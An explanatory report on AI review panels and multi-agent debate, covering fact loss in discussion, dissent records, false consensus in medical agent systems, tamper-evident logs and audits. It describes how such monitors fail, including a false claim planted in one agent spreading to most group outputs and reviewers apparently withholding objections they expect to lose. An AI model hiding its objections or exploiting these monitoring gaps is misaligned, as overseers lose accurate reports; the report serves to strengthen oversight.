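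Almost all the critical facts were present before the discussion. After three rounds, between 22% and 72% of them had disappeared, depending on the model, the topic and which agents could read each other's answers. The agents' positions converged at the same time. Some of the loss would have happened without discussion, because models tend to shorten an answer when they rewrite it. But on the news stories, GPT-4.1 lost 19% of the critical facts when it worked alone for three rounds and 68% in open discussion. The facts that survived were also more general than the ones that were lost.

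Agents may have considered a fact that their final response omits, since any summary leaves things out. The evidence that the losses harm decisions is weaker. Wan and colleagues gave a discussing group uncontroversial dilemmas that a single model had judged correctly with all the facts, and the group got 19.2% of them wrong. Because they chose cases the single model had got right, almost any other method would look worse. They also didn't compare the group with a vote by agents that had the same partial facts.

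Mixing model families helped less than the study suggests. A mixed group of GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 agents kept 60% of the critical facts on news stories, compared with 36% for a mix of GPT versions. But groups of only Gemini 3 or only Qwen 3.5 agents kept 65% and 72% in open discussion. The mixed group may have done better than the GPT group because two of its three models lose fewer facts. Telling agents to be stubborn kept their positions different but didn't preserve the facts.

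A group also becomes easier to mislead as fewer facts remain in its discussion. Wan and colleagues gave false information to one GPT-4.1 agent in a group, and that information appeared in 58.9% of the group's final outputs, even though GPT-4.1 had identified every falsehood when it saw the whole article. They suggest keeping a shared ledger of evidence so that facts stay available even when agents stop repeating them.

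### What reconciles the results

Much of the apparent conflict comes from the choice of baseline. Debate usually beats a single answer from one model, but much of that advantage comes from having several answers. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which debate did not consistently beat a matched sample-and-vote baseline on questions with known answers.

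The other important difference is whether reviewers have information that the others lack. In the tests by Choi and colleagues and by Hao and colleagues, copies of one model read the same question and had no private documents or test results. They mostly learned from the exchange how the other copies had voted, which a majority vote already takes into account. In the hiring task, a vote on the first answers fails because most agents lack the facts they need. Sharing what they know would give them those facts, which a better way of counting votes can't do.

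Discussion can still help when everyone has the same material, if one reviewer notices a mistake, such as a wrong step in a proof, and the others can recognise it once they see it. Support from others also makes a large difference. In another experiment, Hao and colleagues controlled how many of an agent's four peers gave the right answer. The agent was right 5.6% of the time with no correct peer, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. In ordinary debates, about half of the agents that were wrong and stayed wrong on their own had no correct peer.

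Discussion is less promising when the reviewers are built on similar models. If they all share a misconception, none of them can learn the right answer from a peer. If only one avoids it, that reviewer faces a majority that is wrong and often confident. Its objection is more likely to persuade the others if it includes something they can check.

Most of the evidence against debate comes from small or older models, so it may understate what current frontier models can do. But greater ability alone probably won't remove the problem, since the reasoning models in the hiring task were much newer than GPT-4o mini and still gained less from discussion.

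### When to allow discussion and how to run it

By default, the decision should be based on the reviewers' sealed first verdicts. Discussion is worth trying when the reviewers disagree and at least one of them has evidence the others haven't seen, or has found a specific fault the others can check. If they all have the same evidence and the objection is only a general doubt, a new source or an outside test is likely to be more useful than discussion. If they all agree, discussion is unlikely to reveal a mistake they share.

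Giving every reviewer all the evidence at the start may avoid the problem. That works for a short document and a test log. It is harder when the panel divides a long list of checks between separate sessions, because each reviewer then learns things that the others don't.

A discussion that keeps most of the benefit and limits the pressure to conform could run like this:

1. Save the first verdicts and reasons, and don't overwrite them later.
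2. Have each reviewer list the evidence it found on both sides, such as a quotation, a line of code or a test result. Ask specifically for evidence against its own verdict, since reasoning models tend to leave that out.
3. Put the items in a shared ledger with links to their sources. Use a program to copy them in full, so that no chair decides what to leave out.
4. Show every reviewer the ledger and its own first verdict. Leave out names, reputations and the number of votes on each side.
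5. Tell reviewers to give their honest verdict even if they expect to be alone.
6. Collect a second sealed verdict after one round. A reviewer that changes its verdict must name the item in the ledger that changed its mind.
7. If a specific objection remains, check it separately or send the output to a person. Don't hold further rounds until the objector gives in.

An organisation that leaves reputations out of the discussion can still weight the reviewers' verdicts by measured accuracy when it combines them. But announcing the accuracy figures during the discussion would encourage reviewers to copy whoever has the best record. Batra and colleagues found that an agent's stated track record influenced its peers more than its professional status did.

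No study has tested this whole procedure, so an organisation should try it on outputs with known answers before relying on it. The test should compare the second verdicts with the first ones and with those of reviewers that reconsidered alone. Besides overall accuracy, it should count the wrong outputs that every reviewer approved. If the second verdicts are slightly more accurate but more often unanimously wrong, the organisation can still use the discussion to collect evidence, while checking any output that a reviewer objected to in the first round.

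## Recording dissent and acting on it

An organisation can check the outputs that drew a first-round objection only if someone has kept the objections. A plain vote records only the decision, so an answer that two of three reviewers approved later looks the same as one that all three approved. A *dissent record* contains the verdicts and reasons of the reviewers who disagreed with the decision.

### Whether dissent is worth keeping

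The best-supported reason to record dissent is that it identifies outputs that are more likely to be wrong. The table groups the 1,000 answers in the running example by how many of the three reviewers approve them, using the beta-binomial model with an error correlation of 0.4.

| Approvals | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Share that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 811.6 | 6.8 | 0.8% |
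| Two | 53.3 | 10.7 | 17% |
| One | 23.6 | 18.1 | 43% |
| None | 11.5 | 64.4 | 85% |

An answer that draws a single objection is about twenty times as likely to be wrong as one that draws none. A majority rule accepts everything in the first two rows, about 882 answers, of which 17.5 are wrong. If the organisation rechecked only the 64 that drew an objection, it would cover 10.7 of those 17.5 wrong answers. On real items, Kohli's panel also had many more errors where the judges split than where they agreed.

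Recorded dissent also makes it easier to reopen a decision. Suppose a reviewer objects that a source is out of date, and the other two outvote it. If the publisher later corrects the source, someone can search the record to find that answer and any others that relied on the same page. This works only if the reviewer named the source in its objection, instead of just writing "low confidence".

Over time, the record can show which reviewer catches which errors, though the counts build up slowly. In the example, each reviewer makes about 21 lone objections per 1,000 answers, and only three or four of them are right, so a reviewer with six could have been lucky. The record will also overstate how many errors each reviewer catches if the organisation checks only the answers that drew at least one objection. This leaves out the errors that every reviewer approved, so each reviewer appears to catch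 86% of the wrong answers when the true figure is 80%.

Some people also value dissent as a sign that a question has no settled answer. The evidence for this is fairly weak and comes mostly from content moderation.

Finally, a record helps establish who was responsible for a bad decision, since it can show who chose the reviewers and the rule, and who accepted an output despite an objection. It is less reliable as an explanation of a model's verdict, because models often write reasons for a choice they have already made, as Batra and colleagues found.

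### How often medical systems overrule a correct minority

In some medical AI systems, several agents play specialists, such as a radiologist or surgeon, who discuss a patient and settle on an answer as they would in a hospital meeting. Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, examined what happens to disagreement in six such systems. The study first appeared in October 2025, and the figures here come from a later version.

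The researchers ran each system on three sets of text questions and three sets of questions about medical images, with four language model settings for each type, for a total of 14,400 cases. They drew up a list of ten recurring failures from 720 logs of earlier runs. Two clinical experts applied the list to another 360 logs and found nothing to add. A model then checked all 14,400 cases for these failures without influencing the decisions.

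The systems overruled a correct minority in 5.11% of cases. The rate was just under 4% when a system combined the agents' opinions in the first round, and 17% to 19% in later rounds. Part of that increase is probably selection, because cases that go to a second or third round tend to be ones the agents couldn't settle.

The 5.11% is also a share of all the audited cases, including those in which the majority was right or nobody disagreed. The chance that a correct minority will be overruled must therefore be higher. The automated checker adds some uncertainty in both directions. Medical experts examined 200 cases it had flagged, covering all ten failures, and disagreed with 48 of the flags. They also found six failures among 200 cases it had passed. For a failure this rare, even a small share of missed cases could change the total noticeably.

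In one case, an agent in the radiology role correctly identified enlarged ventricles on a scan, but two other agents read the ventricles as normal. The system had the correct reading when it combined the opinions, but it kept the majority's answer. A clinician who saw only that answer would not have known there was anything to check.

Trusting the specialist isn't a reliable fix. In another case, two agents agreed about a pelvic scan, but the system overruled them because the agent labelled "Radiology" disagreed. Zhu and colleagues counted this as a failure because the system relied on the label without checking the image. They found the same deference to a role in 28.76% of cases. These "specialists" are all language models with different instructions, so the label is weak evidence of expertise.

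Reviewers can also reach the same verdict for conflicting reasons. Three agents once chose the same answer to a cancer question using incompatible rules for staging lymph nodes, and the agent that wrote the summary described the conflict as a difference in terminology. At least two of the three must have reasoned incorrectly, but a vote count would show perfect agreement.

The researchers recommend giving clinicians the evidence behind the answer, the votes, the reasons for any dissent, any changes between rounds and any unresolved contradictions. That seems right, although they didn't test whether clinicians would make better decisions with this information.

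### Comparing reasons where they diverge

When reviewers disagree, somebody has to decide whether the minority has a point. Reading every argument in full is slow, and a model that does so may simply side with the majority. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, describe a method called AgentAuditor that looks only at the places where the arguments part ways:

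1. Split each agent's reasoning into short steps.
2. Merge steps that mean the same thing, so that the arguments form a tree. Agents share a branch for as long as they agree.
3. At each fork, give a judge model the steps that lead up to it and the next few steps on each branch.
4. Have the judge choose the branch with the better support, and continue from there until one answer remains. The system can keep more than one branch open in case the judge makes an early mistake.

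In one arithmetic problem about pizzas, most agents had a plausible plan but the wrong answer. One branch of reasoning mixed up quantities for different sizes of pizza, and another counted a person who wasn't in the question. These mistakes were easy to see where the branches split.

The researchers also trained the judge on disputed problems with known answers. They varied whether the majority was right, so that the judge couldn't learn to follow the larger group. The table gives the share of correct decisions on GSM8K and on AMC, a harder set of competition problems. "Majority wrong" covers only problems that at least one agent got right.

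| Method | GSM8K, majority right (%) | GSM8K, majority wrong (%) | AMC, majority right (%) | AMC, majority wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| A model judges the full arguments | 89.6 | 6.7 | 83.3 | 72.7 |
| A model solves the problem again | 76.9 | 34.7 | 75.0 | 3.6 |
| AgentAuditor | 97.3 | 65.4 | 91.7 | 81.8 |

On GSM8K, AgentAuditor chose the right answer in about two thirds of the cases where only a minority had it, and chose a wrong answer in about one in 37 of the cases where the majority was right. It therefore improves on majority voting if there is more than one case with a correct minority for every 24 in which the majority is right. The AMC figures are weaker evidence. Nearly all of them are exact fractions with a denominator of 11 or 12, so they may rest on very few problems.

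Across four multi-agent systems and four benchmarks, the method was about 3.2 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote. It used an average of 973 tokens (word fragments) per problem, compared with 1,762 for having a model judge the full arguments and 2,046 for having one solve the problem again.

These were small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. With the strongest of them, the gain on GSM8K fell to between 0.4 and 0.7 points, because majority voting was already right more than 92% of the time. Training probably accounts for some of the advantage over an ordinary judge, and an organisation with few labelled disputes couldn't easily repeat that training. But the basic idea doesn't require it. If two reviewers disagree about a report, it makes sense to check the first statement they disagree about before asking anyone to reread the whole report.

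### What to put in the record

A dissent record has to contain enough for someone who wasn't there to repeat the check. *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes such a record for AI agents that request changes to a computer system, such as shutting down a server. Each evaluator approves, rejects or abstains, and can attach specific objections. The record includes these verdicts, the information available at the time, the version of the policy that applied and the result. Rejected requests get a complete record too. Review panels also need to keep complete records of rejected outputs, because an organisation that stores only accepted ones can't measure its false rejects.

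Here is an entry for one invented answer from the running example.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Output | Answer 412, version 1: "Revenue grew 12% in 2025." |
| Producer | Model P, release 3.1, prompt version 8 |
| Reviewers | A: model Q, release 5. B: model R, release 2. C: model S, release 4. All used review prompt version 6. |
| Evidence seen | A and B: the company's press release. C: the press release and the annual report. |
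| Sealed verdicts | A: approve. B: approve. C: reject. |
| Reasons | A and B: the press release mentions growth of 12%. C: page 41 of the annual report gives 12% for 2024 and 7% for 2025. |
| Failed replies | A's first reply broke off before the verdict. The software ran A once more. |
| Later changes | B changed to "reject" after seeing page 41. A did not change. |
| Rule | Accept with two sealed approvals, but hold the answer if any reviewer reports a specific fault. |
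| Decision | Held on 3 November. The duty editor rejected it on 4 November. |
| Eventual truth | Wrong. The editor confirmed C's figures in the annual report. |

The versions matter because a developer can update a model without changing its name, and the update may change a reviewer's error rates. The evidence field explains this disagreement, since A and B approved the answer without seeing the page that contradicts it. Failed replies need their own field so that nobody later mistakes them for rejections, as happened in Jain and colleagues' data. The last field should name the source used to establish whether the answer was correct, because an entry that only repeats the panel's verdict can't be used to measure errors.

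The record should always keep each reviewer's first verdict, even if the reviewer later changes it. In one case in the medical audit, an agent chose the right answer about an image but described a surgical clamp that wasn't there. The other agents built on that description, and the group ended up unanimously wrong. The final votes contained no dissent, so only a record of the first verdicts would show that an agent had started with the right answer.

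Keeping all this text is less of a burden than being unable to check a result later. The Claude reviews in Song's study can't be checked because their raw output is lost.

### Sending each dispute to the right place

The right response to a disagreement depends on what the reviewers disagree about. Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient*, sort cases by whether the reviewers reach the same verdict and whether they give similar reasons. Each combination has a default action:

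| | Same verdict | Different verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Similar reasons | Accept the verdict automatically | Send the case to a person |
| Different reasons | Accept the verdict and keep the different explanations | Get more context or hold another round of discussion |

Reviewers who understand a case in the same way but reach different verdicts probably give different weight to competing values such as free expression and protection from abuse, and more facts won't settle that difference. If their reasons differ as well, they may have understood the case differently, and more context could help. Whatever the type of disagreement, high-risk cases always go to a person, and a low-risk case may not be worth escalating.

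Wawer and Chudziak tested the idea on 600 items from a collection of possible hate speech that many people had labelled. Five copies of one model judged whether to keep or remove each item. Each copy's instructions stressed a different concern: harm, context, community norms, free expression or the law. The researchers then compared the four categories with how much the human labellers had disagreed, measured on a scale from 0 to 1.

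| Result from the five copies | Items | Average human disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict, different reasons | 118 | 0.351 |
| Same verdict, similar reasons | 24 | 0.638 |
| Different verdicts, different reasons | 382 | 0.751 |
| Different verdicts, similar reasons | 76 | 0.782 |

People did disagree more on the items that divided the models, but counting votes is enough to show this. The proposal's most important distinction, between disputes over values and disputes over interpretation, rests on the small difference between 0.751 and 0.782, which measures how much people disagreed but not what they disagreed about. The rule for automatic acceptance also looks doubtful, because people disagreed a lot about the 24 items on which the models gave the same verdict for similar reasons.

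When the researchers used the categories to flag the most contested third of the items, they caught 84.5% of those items, but only 40% of the flags were right, compared with 33% for random flagging. This partly supports the idea that dissent can reveal a contested question, but the flags aren't accurate enough to route cases automatically.

The similarity measure may also miss disagreements about plain facts. A program compared the general meaning of the reviewers' written reasons, so it would probably rate "the 12% is for 2025" and "the 12% is for 2024" as very similar.

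A simpler method is to ask each reviewer what would change its verdict. If a reviewer names a document, a calculation or a test, the dispute is factual, and the next step is to get that evidence. If the reviewers agree on all the facts but reach different verdicts, they are applying different criteria. Suppose the answer about revenue is correct but leaves out that most of the growth came from buying another company. Whether that omission makes the answer unacceptable depends on what the organisation wants from its reports.

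Whoever is responsible for the standard should decide that question and write the decision into the reviewers' instructions so that the same dispute doesn't recur. A majority vote is a poor way to settle it, because Condorcet's theorem assumes that one alternative is correct, and a majority of similar models may only reflect the preferences their developers trained into them. The organisation should also label these cases separately in the "eventual truth" field and exclude them from error rates.

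### What courts and a nuclear regulator do with dissent

Courts have kept records of dissent for centuries. In many countries, a judge who disagrees with the majority can publish a separate opinion with the judgment. It doesn't change the result, but later courts can use its reasoning. In 1940, the US Supreme Court ruled eight to one that public schools could require children to salute the flag despite their religious objections. Justice Harlan Stone wrote the dissent. Three years later, the Court overruled the decision.

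That example is unusual, since most dissents never become law. The Court reversed itself so quickly partly because some justices changed their minds and others left. Appeal courts also deal mainly with how to interpret and apply the law, so their history is little guide to how often a lone dissenter is right about a fact. The useful lesson for a review panel is to keep the dissent attached to the decision, where anyone who relies on the decision will find it.

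The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission goes further by requiring an answer. An employee who disagrees with an established agency position can file a *differing professional opinion*. A small panel that didn't take part in the original decision reviews the opinion, usually with one member chosen from the employee's suggestions. A senior manager then makes a written decision, which the employee can appeal. The agency can publish the file if the employee agrees.

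In 2013, Michael Peck, a former senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, used this procedure to challenge how the agency had handled new information about nearby earthquake faults. The review panel disagreed with him, and so did the agency's top manager on appeal in 2014. Much of the argument was about which earthquake standard in the plant's licence applied. Even a very technical dispute can be about criteria as well as facts, and the published file lets outsiders see which parts of this one were about each.

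AI panels could copy this fairly easily. Someone other than the person who accepted an output would be named to write a short reply to each specific objection by a deadline. A model can prepare the evidence, but a reviewer built on the same model as the majority is a poor choice to judge the objection.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires logs for high-risk systems, including many used to select job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. This requirement could cover a review panel built into a recruitment system, but would not normally cover one that checks marketing copy.

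According to the European Commission's copy of *Article 12*, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must make it possible to identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and to monitor how it works in use. The article specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a database. Those logs must identify the people who verified the results.

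*Article 19*, as reproduced by activeMind.legal, requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. *Article 26*, as summarised by the European Commission, sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the systems.

These duties don't apply yet. Many would have applied from 2 August 2026 under the original Act, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The change entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

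High-risk systems already on the market before the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly on or after that date. Those intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

Article 12 doesn't mention individual reviewers' verdicts or dissent. It also doesn't settle whether a disagreement is relevant to identifying a risk, in which case the system would have to be able to log it. Six months may also be too short a time to keep records, because an employer might not discover for a year that a panel wrongly approved an assessment of a candidate, and by then the record of the objection could be gone. Organisations that want to learn from their records will often need to keep them longer, within the limits of data protection law.

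### Logs that reveal tampering

Someone who overruled a correct objection has a motive to delete it. A *tamper-evident* log lets other people detect the deletion, though it doesn't prevent it. The log relies on a *hash*, a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. Changing even one character of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash.

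An Internet-Draft by G (2026), in *COGITATOR Witness Protocol*, applies this to the actions of AI agents. An Internet-Draft is a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. This one expired on 11 October 2026 and isn't a standard. Despite its title, the "witness" here is the record itself and not a reviewer. The method works roughly as follows:

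1. Save the agent's steps, tool calls and settings in a fixed format, including any actions that a safety rule blocked.
2. Calculate a hash for each file.
3. List those hashes in another file, and calculate a hash of the list. This final hash is the *witness root*.
4. Publish the root. Anyone who later receives the files can repeat the calculation and compare the results.

If somebody changed reviewer C's verdict on answer 412 from "reject" to "approve", the root would no longer match. But someone who controlled both the files and the only copy of the root could replace both. The draft therefore recommends registering the root with an outside service, which issues a receipt showing the time of registration. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, IETF, June 2026) describes the general design of such services. An older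 proposal, announced in the IETF's *I-D Action* notice, would add signatures from several outside servers, so that an attacker who stole the log operator's key still couldn't pass off a false log as the public one.

A panel could also use receipts to protect its sealed verdicts. It would register a hash of each verdict before any reviewer saw another's, which would prove that nobody changed a first verdict later. Each verdict file should include a random number, because otherwise anyone could hash "approve" and "reject" and see which one matched.

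All of this shows only that the record hasn't changed since somebody calculated the root. G's introduction overstates this by promising proof of "what provably happened". If the software records the wrong verdict, the hash protects the wrong verdict. An organisation could run three panels and register only the one it liked. If all three reviewers approve a false statement, the log proves only that they approved it.

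The draft also requires that repeating a run produce the same root. But the files include the start and finish times, so a genuine repeat would fail this test unless it copied the old times. Even a perfect repeat would show only that the system gives the same result twice, and that result could still be wrong.

Most organisations should first make sure their records are complete and somebody reads them. Tamper-evident logs become worthwhile when outsiders, such as regulators or customers, need to rely on the records without trusting the organisation that keeps them.

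### When dissent is noise, goes unread or never appears

Most lone objections in the running example are mistaken, since 53 of the 64 answers that drew one are correct. An objection should therefore normally trigger a check instead of blocking the answer. Running the objecting reviewer again in a new session can expose a random error, but a reviewer that always marks down short answers will raise the same objection again.

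People may stop reading objections that are usually wrong. The 64 checks would also take 16 hours for every 1,000 answers, at 15 minutes each. An organisation with less time should start with objections that name a specific fault, concern a harmful kind of error or come from a reviewer whose objections have often been right. It should also track how many objections received a reply, because an archive of mostly unanswered objections gives a false impression of oversight.

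Some dissent never reaches the record, because a reviewer may withhold an objection when it is likely to be outvoted. Sealed first verdicts reduce that problem, but they don't help when every reviewer misses the error. Yang and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for AgentAuditor, which has nothing to compare if every agent follows the same wrong reasoning. The record contains no objections to such errors, so the organisation can find them only by checking some of the undisputed answers.

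## Checking the outputs on which every reviewer agrees

Many review systems send an output for a further check only if the reviewers disagree. This can't catch a *false consensus*, where every reviewer approves a wrong output, because the votes are the same as for a correct output. In the running example with a correlation of 0.4, about 818 answers get unanimous approval, and 6.8 of them (0.8%) are wrong. If the errors were independent, 0.8 out of 772 (0.1%) would be wrong. A fourth reviewer of the same kind would approve about five of the 6.8 wrong answers.

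*Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a search for flaws in security software in which three AI agents read the same specification and all misread the order in which it stored bytes. A stronger agent that started without their context caught the mistake. In another search, the agents unanimously dismissed a real vulnerability because they thought an attack would need a 174 MB file, but an agent with a different task found an attack that needed 4.8 KB.

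### Measuring false consensus

Zhou and Lin (2026), in *JuryProbe*, propose testing a panel for this danger before relying on its approvals. Their method gives the reviewers claims that are known to be false and looks only at which ones they approve. It first calculates the average correlation between the reviewers' mistakes on these claims. It then calculates the *false-consensus lift*:

lift = q / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)

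Here q is the share of false claims that all m reviewers approve, and p₁ to pₘ are the shares that the individual reviewers approve. The denominator is the value of q expected if the reviewers' errors were independent. In the running example, the lift is 0.068 / (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), or about 8.5.

The method labels a panel high-risk if it meets three conditions:

- The correlation is above 0.15.
- The lift is above 1.5.
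- The number of false consensuses is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.05). To test this, a program randomly reassigns each reviewer's mistakes to different claims 3,000 times and counts how often the shuffled panel is unanimously wrong at least as often as the real one.

Zhou and Lin took true claims from FEVER, a collection of factual claims with supporting evidence, and made false versions by changing a number or a name. One false version gave the release date of the film *Pacific Rim* as 14 July 2013 instead of 12 July. Three small open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B, judged 300 true and 300 false claims of each type without any source to consult.

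| | Changed numbers | Changed names |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between mistaken approvals | 0.402 | 0.368 |
| False claims that all three approved | 15.9% | 3.1% |
| Share expected if errors were independent | 5.1% | 0.17% |
| False-consensus lift | 3.13 | 18.13 |
| False claims that all three approved when given a trusted reference | 0% | 0% |

The correlations cover all the false claims. The other rows cover only those that GPT-4o identified as false (214 with changed numbers and 286 with changed names), which removes some of the hardest items.

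The less serious problem has the larger lift. Individual reviewers approved few of the claims with changed names, so almost no false consensus would be expected if their errors were independent, and nine cases were enough to produce a lift of 18. In a third set, a single false consensus among 296 claims produced a lift of 54.55. A high lift shows that the reviewers' errors are not independent, but the organisation also needs to know how many wrong outputs get through.

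### Giving the reviewers a source

The last row of the table shows the results when the same three models judged the claims again with a trusted reference. This is close to a best case, because each reference directly contradicted the changed number or name, and the models only had to compare two short texts.

A harder test used SciFact, a set of scientific claims paired with abstracts of published papers. The three reviewers unanimously approved 10 of 190 false claims when they didn't have the abstracts and none when they did. The average correlation between their errors fell from 0.31 to 0.11 with the abstracts, so the remaining errors still weren't independent.

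The experiments also show that checking only disagreements misses errors that all the reviewers share. When the reviewers had no sources, a majority approved 42.7% of the claims with changed numbers. Rechecking only the disputed claims against references cut this to 20.1%, and the reviewers had unanimously approved every false claim that remained. Rechecking every majority approval cut it to zero. For claims with changed names, the three figures were 11.9%, 3.5% and zero.

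Rechecking approvals doesn't recover correct outputs that the panel rejected. In these tests the panel accepted only 58% to 64% of the true claims. Checking every claim against a reference would have recovered the rest, but it would have required two to three times as many grounded verdicts.

When the risk measurement labels a panel high-risk, the method rechecks every majority approval. In all 34 high-risk test runs that Zhou and Lin compared, this gave the same results as rechecking every approval without measuring risk. The measurement is therefore mainly useful for deciding whether an organisation can skip checking the sources.

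It skipped them in all ten runs on self-contradictory claims. This saved about 85 references per 300 claims and raised the false-accept rate from 0.9% to 1.3%. But Zhou and Lin built that set to be easy for the reviewers. They didn't establish when it is safe to trust agreement on ordinary claims without a source.

A low-risk label can also go out of date. When the researchers replaced the self-contradictory claims with ones containing changed numbers, the panel that had passed the test approved 42.9% of the false claims. An organisation would have to repeat the test with fresh labelled items whenever its outputs change. Checking every approval against a source is simpler if the organisation has the resources to do it.

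#### References that a search has to find

Most organisations don't have a trusted passage ready for each claim, so Zhou and Lin also gave the reviewers sentences found by BM25, a standard keyword search. BM25 found relevant evidence for only 30% of the false SciFact claims when it returned one sentence, and 44% when it returned three. The majority's false-accept rate still fell from 21.1% to about 2%.

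However, the panel accepted only 30% to 33% of the true claims, compared with 59.5% without references and about 50% with the full abstracts. The reviewers seem to have rejected many claims that the search results did not confirm. Poor search can therefore make a panel look safe while making it much less useful.

Stronger reviewers still needed sources. A panel of larger models, with 27 to 72 billion parameters, accepted 73% of the true claims, compared with 59% for the small panel, but it also unanimously approved 21 of the 190 false claims, compared with the small panel's 10. Rechecking the larger models' approvals with abstracts left only two false accepts.

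### When unanimity lowers confidence

Unanimous agreement is sometimes a reason for suspicion. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) considers witnesses trying to pick a criminal out of a police line-up. In a properly run line-up, each witness picks the suspect 52% of the time if the suspect is guilty and about 13% of the time if not. But suppose that 1% of line-ups are biased, perhaps because the suspect looks different from everyone else, and that each witness in those line-ups picks the suspect 90% of the time regardless of guilt.

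Suppose also that half of all suspects are guilty. If n witnesses all pick the suspect, Bayes' theorem gives:

P(guilty) = G / (G + I)

G = 0.99 × 0.52ⁿ + 0.01 × 0.9ⁿ

I = 0.99 × 0.133ⁿ + 0.01 × 0.9ⁿ

With three witnesses, G is 0.146 and I is 0.0096, so the probability of guilt is 94%. With ten, G is 0.0049 and I is 0.0035, and the probability falls to 59%. Ten witnesses at a fair line-up would almost never all pick the suspect, even if the suspect were guilty, so their unanimity suggests that the line-up was biased.

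Gunn and colleagues connect this to a rule in ancient Jewish law that required a court of 23 judges to acquit a defendant if all of them wanted a death sentence.

Confidence falls much less when the reviewers normally agree. Suppose 1% of the answers in the running example involve a common fault, such as a misleading source that every reviewer reads, and each reviewer has a 99% chance of approving any of those answers, right or wrong. Their errors are otherwise independent. By the same calculation, 0.23% of unanimous approvals are wrong with three reviewers, 0.14% with five and 0.16% with nine.

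Confidence barely falls after the fifth reviewer, but it stays far below what we would expect if the reviewers erred independently, which is one wrong answer in 11 million for nine reviewers. For most AI panels, the fault the reviewers share limits how much extra reviewers can help. A unanimous verdict would be suspicious in itself only where good outputs usually draw some objections, as essays might.

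Gunn and colleagues give a similar example from cryptography. A standard test for prime numbers wrongly passes a composite number at most a quarter of the time, so 64 rounds should reduce the risk to at most one in 2¹²⁸. But a memory fault could make the program pass every number. Further rounds on the same machine can't reduce the risk below the chance of that fault.

### How well agreement predicts accuracy

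Agreement carries some information, and *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* examines how much. The study compared GPT-4.1 with Claude and also collected 265,000 answers from three sizes of GPT-4.1. Fifty-three people on a graduate computer science course each ran some of the tests, asking a model each question 50 times. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, and AIME, a mathematics competition.

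In every test, the majority answer was more likely to be right when agreement was higher, but the relationship was weak. The rank correlation was between 0.20 and 0.38 on GPQA and between 0.31 and 0.59 on AIME, where there are many possible wrong answers. Agreement was least informative for the largest model. In 77% of the GPQA results, at least 80% of its answers agreed, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The largest model was more consistent than the middle-sized model but no more accurate.

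The author checked three Claude models on a small set of GPQA questions and found the same pattern. Claude Opus 4.7 was more consistent than Sonnet 4.6, but its high-agreement answers were wrong more often (36% against 20%). The cross-company comparison was inconclusive for Opus but clearer for the two smaller Claude models. Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1 chose the same wrong option on 10 of the 15 questions both got wrong, and Sonnet and GPT-4.1 did so on 10 of 14. Both figures are about twice what chance would produce.

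Some of the agreement on GPQA was on an option's position rather than its content. When the researcher shuffled the options, the middle-sized model's majority answer had the same content as before on only 35% of the questions. A few answer keys may also be wrong. The 48% error rate comes from repeated answers by single models, so it isn't an estimate for a mixed review panel.

In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the GPT-4.1 data. They simulated independent answers from a model with a stable preference for particular wrong answers to each question. The simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement in wrong majorities on GPQA, and 59% to 78% on AIME.

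The study recommends using agreement where it varies and not treating a high score as proof. Stopping once the answers had converged used 60% fewer samples without increasing the error rate, but agreement was much less useful for deciding which answers to accept without a check.

### Searching for evidence against the verdict

One way to find suspicious approvals is to challenge them. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, had Qwen3-8B answer each medical exam question eight times. All eight first answers agreed on 746 questions from the MedQA test, and 100 of the unanimous answers were wrong. On a set of expert-level questions, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

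For each unanimous answer, the researchers had the model write searches for evidence that might contradict it. The model then saw the results and answered eight more times. Across three sets of questions, the new majority answer differed from the original for 14.0% to 26.5% of the wrong answers but only 3.3% to 5.5% of the right ones. Merely telling the model to play devil's advocate changed none of the 746 MedQA answers, so the evidence caused the changes.

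However, the model kept most of its wrong answers when challenged. In a MedQA run with neutral instructions, it abandoned 12.0% of its wrong answers (about 12) and 3.6% of its right ones (about 23). About a third of the abandoned answers were wrong, compared with 13% of all unanimous answers. The challenge is therefore a good way to choose which answers to check first, but passing it is weak evidence that an answer is right.

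Wang and colleagues also scored how well the reasons behind each unanimous answer supported one another. They combined this score with the challenge and declined to answer about 45% of the unanimous questions, which reduced the error rate to 9.0%.

### Random audits

The most direct way to learn how many unanimous approvals are wrong is to audit a random sample, establishing the truth by other means. If a share r of the approvals is wrong, the chance of finding no errors in n audits is (1 − r)ⁿ. For 300 audits and an error rate of 1%, this is 4.9%. Finding no errors in 300 audits therefore shows, with about 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1%.

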